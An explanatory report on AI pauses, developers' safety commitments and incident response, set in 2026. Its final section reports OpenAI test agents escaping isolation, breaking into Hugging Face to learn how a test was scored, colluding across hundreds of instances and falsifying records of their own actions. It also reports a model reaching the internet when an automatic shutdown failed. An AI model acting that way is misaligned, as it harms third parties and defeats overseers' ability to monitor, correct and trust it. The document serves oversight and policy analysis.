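# Pauses and slowdowns by AI developers and the ability to respond to incidents and misuse

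## What do pausing, slowing down and responding to an incident mean?

A pause in AI development stops a stated activity, such as training, testing or releasing models above a given level of capability. A slowdown, often called pacing in the industry, deliberately reduces the rate of work. Both usually concern frontier models, the ones at or near the highest capability yet reached, and both are intended to allow time to understand and secure such models. Models already in use can still cause harm during that time. In the narrow sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, without anyone intending it, while misuse is deliberate use of a system to do harm. Frameworks for incident response often count misuse as an incident too. Responding to either means finding out what is happening, stopping it and repairing the damage, which may require the same staff,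 computers and models that a pause leaves idle. How much a pause interferes with a response depends on which activity stops and what the response requires.

### How developers build and use a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into overlapping stages that need different amounts of data, labour and computing power. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and it learns general patterns from them. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Later training, usually called post-training, turns the resulting base model into something useful. It takes less computing power but a great deal of labour. Staff train the model further on chosen examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones.

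Developers alternate between later training and testing until the results satisfy them. A model can then go into internal use, where the company's own staff use it, for instance, to write code or help build the next model. When the developer releases the model, outsiders can use it through an app or an interface on which other companies build products. After release, the developer continues to correct the model with short extra rounds of training, known as fine-tuning, which do not require repeating pretraining.

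A pause can apply to any of these stages. Business Standard, in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model internally for research on more capable successors. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September 2026. Pauses also tend to exempt some activities. During Anthropic's delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued and dozens of engineers moved from capability work to safety and security.

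### Kinds of restraint

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the idea of a pause to a wide public. This open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The demand was narrower than its reputation, since it covered only new training above that level of capability and companies could have gone on correcting GPT-4 itself. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), a notice from the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, quotes the letter's reason, which was that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems. More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter but had not expected it to stop the companies, told The Guardian (2023) that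 executives could not halt because they were locked in a "race to the bottom".

A slowdown is harder to define than a pause, because any project could go faster. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when AI systems above a specified capability appear in a given jurisdiction. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the term more loosely. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress will stay rapid but be slower than it could be because safety work such as monitoring has real costs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, extends the term to an agreement among governments on "full pacing, or even 'pause'".

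Who sets a limit and who can lift it matter as much as how strict it is. Unilateral restraint is a limit that one developer or country sets for itself and can lift by itself. Anthropic's delay is an example, because the company chose the date and can shorten or extend the wait without asking anyone. Under mutual restraint, each party accepts a limit in exchange for the others accepting one, as the Cold War powers did when they capped their missiles. A conditional commitment is a promise to pause or slow down if others verifiably do the same, or if a stated threshold is crossed. For example, a company might promise to stop training once a model proves able to help build a biological weapon.

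Real proposals mix these types. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common limits and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). His proposal is mutual because it would bind all developers, and conditional because the limits would move only when the milestone is reached. Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but has not said what the first limit should be.

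### The five tasks of a response

Reporting an incident is separate from responding to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines reporting as formally notifying an authority after a qualifying event, and response as containing the event, limiting its effects and recovering from it. The Forum, an industry body, warns that a duty to report does not give anyone the capacity to act.

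An early framework for that capacity is *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which applies the standard computer security cycle of preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery to models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Later frameworks mostly keep this cycle but apply it to other problems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events in which humans lose control of an AI system by their severity and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only the catastrophic cases. *AIR* (2026) builds detection, containment and recovery into the software of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that a national standards committee, TC260, has adopted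 for AI the four-phase scheme in China's emergency law for disasters and epidemics. Even so, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds existing response models poorly suited to frontier AI and calls for tested playbooks and joint exercises. The same five tasks recur across the frameworks under different names: detecting the problem, diagnosing it, containing it, repairing it and warning others.

**Detecting** a problem depends on staff who watch around the clock, computing power to screen the model's inputs and outputs, and permission to keep testing models in service. Detection has gaps even without a pause. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026)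 tested ten documented incidents in the wide sense, including a state-sponsored spying campaign, against eight criteria and compared these with the law. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are mostly triggered only once harm is confirmed. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers set by training) is reportable only if death, injury or property damage follows, but the developer may never see what the thief does next.

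**Diagnosis** starts with collecting evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests that the response team spend the first six hours securing logs, recording which model versions were involved and writing down the full sequence of prompts and outputs, before anyone settles on an explanation. The team must also run the model again to learn whether the behaviour repeats. An invented case in O'Brien and colleagues' framework shows why such tests matter. A model starts giving customers answers unrelated to their questions, and the security team shuts it down within hours, suspecting a hack. Only later tests reveal that the model itself had hijacked customers' requests to get more computing power. The company then has to check whether its older models could do the same before bringing them back.

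To **contain** a problem, the developer needs control over the deployed model and someone with the authority to exercise that control. O'Brien and colleagues list measures of rising severity: blocking users, limiting how often they can query the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and full shutdown. Most of these don't require training a model, but they do require a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, because an energy company or an emergency service may depend on the model. For the extreme case of a system that actively resists control, Gruetzemacher includes a "countermeasure AI" among the first steps, and this could well be a model not yet released.

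**Repair** can require further training. Disabling an account stops one user from designing a pathogen, but to remove the model's ability to help the next user, the developer has to change the model, then run experiments to confirm that the fix holds and has broken nothing else. Fine-tuning can make many of these changes, but some flaws are harder to fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that filtering harmful material out of the training data protects a model against malicious retraining ten times more effectively than adding defences afterwards. A developer that wants this protection for an existing model may have to pretrain a new one. After misuse, any networks that an attacker has damaged also need repair.

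**Warning others** takes staff, contacts and legal protection. A flaw in one company's model may exist in its rivals' models too. In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum fears that firms will share less if sharing a finding automatically triggers a duty to report it to a regulator.

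For a stop without any exemptions, the stages of development and the five tasks meet as follows.

| Stop to | Detect | Diagnose | Contain | Repair | Warn others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks fixes that need a new base model | No effect |
| Later training | May delay better misuse filters | Blocks experiments on retrained copies | No effect on bans, limits or shutdown | Blocks most changes to the model | No effect |
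| Testing | Blocks regular checks of models in service | Blocks attempts to reproduce the fault | Leaves doubt about whether an older model is a safe fallback | Leaves no way to confirm a fix | Warnings carry less detail |
| Internal use of new models | Matters if a new model does the monitoring | Matters if staff need a new model to analyse the fault | Matters only if a new model serves as a countermeasure | Matters if a new model writes or checks the fix | No effect |
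| Release | No effect | No effect | No effect if an older model can step in | Keeps a finished fix from users | Information still flows; a new defensive model does not |

Stopping testing harms incident response most broadly, while stopping the training that follows pretraining harms it most directly. Delaying pretraining has little effect on a response that lasts hours or days, because a new base model would take weeks or months anyway. Exemptions for repair and safety testing would remove most of the conflicts in the table, but someone would have to judge whether a given training run repairs a model or makes it more capable, and both use largely the same techniques.

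### Why open-weight models lie outside a developer's pause

The containment and repair measures described so far require the developer to have control of its model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined users will find another copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also remove the safeguards with a little retraining. So a pause affects only the developer's next model. If Meta stopped all training tomorrow, every downloaded copy of its Llama models would still work.

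The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year at the end of 2025. Open-weight models can also create work for developers that have paused. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, attackers use a leaked model to craft prompts that defeat the filters of a stronger, closed one. The closed model's developer withdraws it, then trains new defences against a copy of the leaked model. A company that had pledged to stop all training could withdraw its model but could not train the new defences.

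### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of November 2026

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking for a six-month pause.
- **September 2023:** The six months ran out without a pause, while the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to hearings in the US Congress and a stricter draft of the EU's AI law.
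- **July 2026:** More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, as reported by Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei called for a slower pace, and within nine hours Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
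- **September 2026:** OpenAI paused most training and evaluation of its capable models after one of them had bypassed safeguards and reached the internet.
- **22 November 2026:** Pachocki proposed common limits for all developers.
- **30 November 2026:** Anthropic announced its delay and its waiting period, and hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence.

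## What have AI developers promised, and on what conditions?

Few of AI developers' promises about slowing down would require a company to stop a particular activity at a known level of capability. Most depend on what rivals do, or on laws and thresholds that do not exist yet. The wording also matters in an emergency, because a company limited by a law or an agreement may have to wait for a regulator or a competitor before it can respond.

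### The promise that Anthropic made in 2023 and dropped in 2026

Anthropic came closest to an unconditional promise. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Once a model reached a given capability, the company had to put in place a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet tell what much stronger models would require. Anthropic would neither train nor release a model without adequate safeguards, so the policy was in effect a promise to pause. The 2023 text allowed the company to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it, but only in consultation with governments.

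Anthropic applied this mechanism in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. They include classifiers, models that screen users' requests and the AI's answers to detect help with chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the promise. The policy lists the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do. It separately lists measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need, but that it does not commit to taking on its own. Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation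 has not yet arisen.

In a post on the same day, Anthropic (2026) added more practical reasons. The company often could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing such tests does not prove that the risk is high. A longer trial with laboratory work gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are released before such studies end. The US government had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards at the higher levels may also be impossible for any single company to achieve. The research organisation RAND considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would meet them easily. It decided that this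 would go against the purpose of the policy, and rewrote the policy instead.

The case that Anthropic broke its word rests largely on when it withdrew the promise, which was before the most expensive levels came into force. The promise was valuable because it did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic says it already expected in 2023 that one firm could hardly meet the later levels alone, and that it hoped governments would be coordinating by then. Critics can also point to earlier changes, which Anthropic (2026) logs on its website. In October 2024, after completing a round of tests three days late, the company extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must keep out.

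Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, it published each new version, and it openly gave up the promise before it had broken it. This is a good defence against a charge of deceit but a weaker one against a charge of unreliability, because a rival or regulator that had counted on Anthropic to stop at ASL-4 could no longer do so and had no say in the change.

### What is left of Anthropic's pause

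The remaining commitments to delay are conditional. An appendix on competitors covers two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic currently uses this term for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** The company has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
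- **All close competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then hold back its own models until it matches the others' safety.

If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard and Anthropic could copy it at no greater cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

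So Anthropic has not promised any delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless or keeps its safety measures secret. That situation seems more likely than either of the two in the appendix, since both require firm evidence about what rivals are doing in private.

Neither commitment has an exception for emergencies or defensive work. Anthropic hardly needs one, because it judges for itself whether the conditions hold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve. The board can also change the policy after consulting the Trust.

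Three amendments followed in the spring of 2026, none of which restored the 2023 promise. Version 3.1 (April) made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Version 3.3 (May) revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

### Slowing down if others do

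In June 2026 Anthropic returned to the idea of slowing down, now with a condition. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, said that it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. This is weaker than a promise, and the condition can be met only if there is some way to check whether rivals have slowed down.

In the passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, the July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, calls for an international effort to develop the means of pacing "automated AI development". The passage sets no date or level at which to slow down, and the employees could not bind their employers. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* presented the statement more strongly, as a call to slow down, and reported that Altman and other leaders supported pacing.

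Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development. In addition, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, in an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. An extra year or two now, he argues, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

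1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors lasting access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

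Anthropic has committed only to the first step, admitting evaluators, which is meant to make a later slowdown verifiable but does not itself stop any development. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman agreed to admit evaluators on the same terms. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the evaluators have not received the full access an employee has, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

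Amodei wants government support for the second step because antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, makes some forms of coordination difficult. Since legislation is slow, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The third step mainly concerns China. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the deal Amodei has in mind. The deal would ban certain uses, such as designing biological weapons, require tests before release, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. The United States would keep its export controls on chips throughout. Amodei's list of steps has no clause for emergencies, although the evaluators' duty to report incidents could help outsiders learn of one.

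### A waiting period in law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for frontier developers. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not, which is also a promise to pause, conditional on the company's own belief. Thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why Anthropic would notice that it had been wrong.

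Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles, two of which limit speed. Under the other three, developers would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. All frontier companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

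Under the first of these limits, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement, but still let staff use AI as an aid.

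Most of an emergency response could proceed during such a wait, because only one use of the new model would be illegal. From the first day, the developer could use it to trace an intruder or write a patch for a hospital's software. But if the response required changing a frontier model, such as retraining it to resist a new method of attack, the developer could use the new model only if this counted as safety work, and a regulator might not agree that it did.

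The second limit, which Amodei prefers to a cap on computing power, depends on capability. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei gives no figures. A company that wanted to exceed one in an emergency would presumably need the agency's permission (a consent rule) rather than only having to inform it (a notice rule).

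Amodei also wants the law to set a minimum that US states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He argues that a law is necessary because, under self-regulation, a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public. He presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Some critics want much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much, because a company could meet a requirement for risk reports in name only.

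### OpenAI's thresholds and how to measure them

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal that depends on agreement among developers. It calls for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. It proposes that the test for the first threshold be whether people can still monitor what the models do, because monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

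To locate the thresholds, OpenAI would use perplexity, the measure that Pachocki favours, together with other evaluations. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The score depends on the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

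With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to this number. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to less than 2.3.

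Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a better predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly put it to use. Progress on prediction is therefore an early sign of new abilities. It could also serve as a measure no matter how much of the research AI takes over. Pachocki thinks this matters because AI may drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. A cap on computing power would miss such advances if they let a developer get more from the same chips.

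Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces four weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. A score does not correspond to any particular task. It also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. No text is perfectly predictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Near that limit, a small improvement could mean a large increase in intelligence.

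The most serious weakness of perplexity as a limit on pace is that it misses progress made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi found little difference in OpenAI's own figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. OpenAI had made nearly all of that progress after pretraining, so a limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2. In an emergency, however, a limit on only the base model's perplexity would have the advantage of leaving developers free to repair existing models by fine-tuning. The other evaluations that OpenAI wants to add might extend the limit to later training, but they could also restrict these repairs.

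The proposal also lacks the details that would make it binding. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman give governments no specific role and do not say what the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores because the company calculates them on its internal code. Altman and Brockman name defence against cyberattacks as a reason to build more capable AI, but do not exempt that work from the limits.

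### What the White House Accord requires

The one document that all the large American developers have signed does not limit pace. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* gives most of its wording. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

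- monitoring of its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and measures to keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

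The Accord is voluntary and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, establishes no common auditor or testing method. It sets no threshold at which a company must stop and no limit on how fast companies may build new models. Its provisions concern finding and fixing faults, so it does more to help companies respond to incidents than to slow development. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and acknowledged that turning the commitments into law later might make sense. Altman hopes to use these meetings to discuss limits based on perplexity.

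### The pact that did not materialise

Altman had hinted at a separate agreement among the companies. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported on 12 September that he wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside, and that a coordinated plan might come soon. He also told employees that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and try to coordinate with other laboratories, according to *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (Free Press Journal).

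Inc. Russia, citing The Information, gives a less hopeful account of another talk to staff. Altman complained that there were few proposals for a speed limit on AI and that hardly any were viable, and said that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its rivals. He described possible forms of control, including an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a joint laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI but had not agreed on the main questions.

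No agreement to slow down had become public by the end of November. In their 30 November statement, Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, information that a working agreement would have provided.

The other large developers have promised less. Google DeepMind adopted a similar framework within months of the first version of Anthropic's, and Hassabis endorsed pacing in September. But some of its researchers doubt OpenAI's measure and point out that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate. Musk publicly replied to Amodei that "Dario is right", but this did not commit xAI to any specific action.

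Meta is the most reluctant. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg welcoming the Accord's controls and audits as "a significant positive step". According to Inc. Russia, however, he and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose the kind of regulation the other companies are discussing because they think it would mainly protect the market leaders from competition. An agreement without Meta would leave out a company with the means to train frontier models, which would make it harder to meet Anthropic's second condition for a delay, that all close competitors be careful.

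### The commitments and proposals compared

| Text | Trigger | Scope | Conditionality | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026 | A model needs safeguards that are not ready | Training and release | Applied whatever rivals did; Anthropic could amend it | Extreme emergencies, in the 2023 text |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026, clear lead | A highly capable model and no competitor close behind | Development and release, as long as needed | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | None |
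| Anthropic's policy since February 2026, careful competitors | All close competitors can show that they have contained the risk | Development and release, until Anthropic matches them | Depends on every close competitor | None |
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic, later OpenAI) | None; permanent | Stops nothing | Each company acts alone | Not needed |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | Completion of a much more capable model | Using it to advance the next frontier models, for 60 to 90 days | Requires a law; an agency could extend the wait | Safety work |
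| Amodei's proposed capability thresholds | A model exceeds a threshold without matching gains in safety | Training or deployment | Requires a law; an agency would set the thresholds | None specified |
| OpenAI's proposed thresholds | A developer reaches a threshold without sufficient safeguards | Progress beyond the threshold | Requires common standards among developers | None |
| White House Accord | None; permanent | Stops nothing | Voluntary for each signatory | Not needed |

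## What happened when developers stopped or delayed work in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed part of their work on frontier models several times between July and November 2026. Most of these stops followed an incident and lasted days or weeks. They affected training, testing and internal use, while customers kept using released models. Anthropic had no incident to contain when it delayed work in November.

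### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, running them as agents in isolated environments with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help them cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to an earlier OpenAI notice (2026), they used accounts on four other online services as well. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

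Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security team stopped it and made it public on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its investigators traced the intrusion to the company the next day. The company had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much this mattered. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

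OpenAI let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They concluded that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Their written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they still joined, partly to help the other agents. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small, but they matter for incident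 response because investigators depend on these records.

The investigators took no payment and spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their investigation dealt mostly with 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier events in training and OpenAI's repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

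### OpenAI's stops from July to September

In its first stop, an emergency measure, OpenAI ended the test runs, encrypted the research model mainly responsible, and cut off researchers' access to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked each project before letting it resume. In a separate case that month, OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

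A second reason to slow down came from tests of Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release and that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and stop internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, and that it had told the White House it planned to delay the release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the "critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at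 that level, and the company had never before paused any development for safety reasons. Of the stops in 2026, this one comes closest to a conditional commitment that worked as written.

OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the part of later training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards, but many other projects had to wait until staff moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI first moved research on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), which implies that the stop had also affected some of that research.

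The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a sum. It did say that monitoring adds a lasting overhead of roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

The large run restarted on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, but some smaller experiments stayed on hold. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later, the model came out as GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), just under four weeks after the first warning.

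The evidence on whether this was long enough is mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

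None of these stops applied to models already in service, and security defenders gained more access during them. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models' cyber capabilities. But defenders had to wait for Astra. At launch, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and others were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

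### The pause of September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training reached a public chatbot on the internet, although it should have been working offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system, built up over the summer, raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August OpenAI had told its staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss an alert of the highest severity as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

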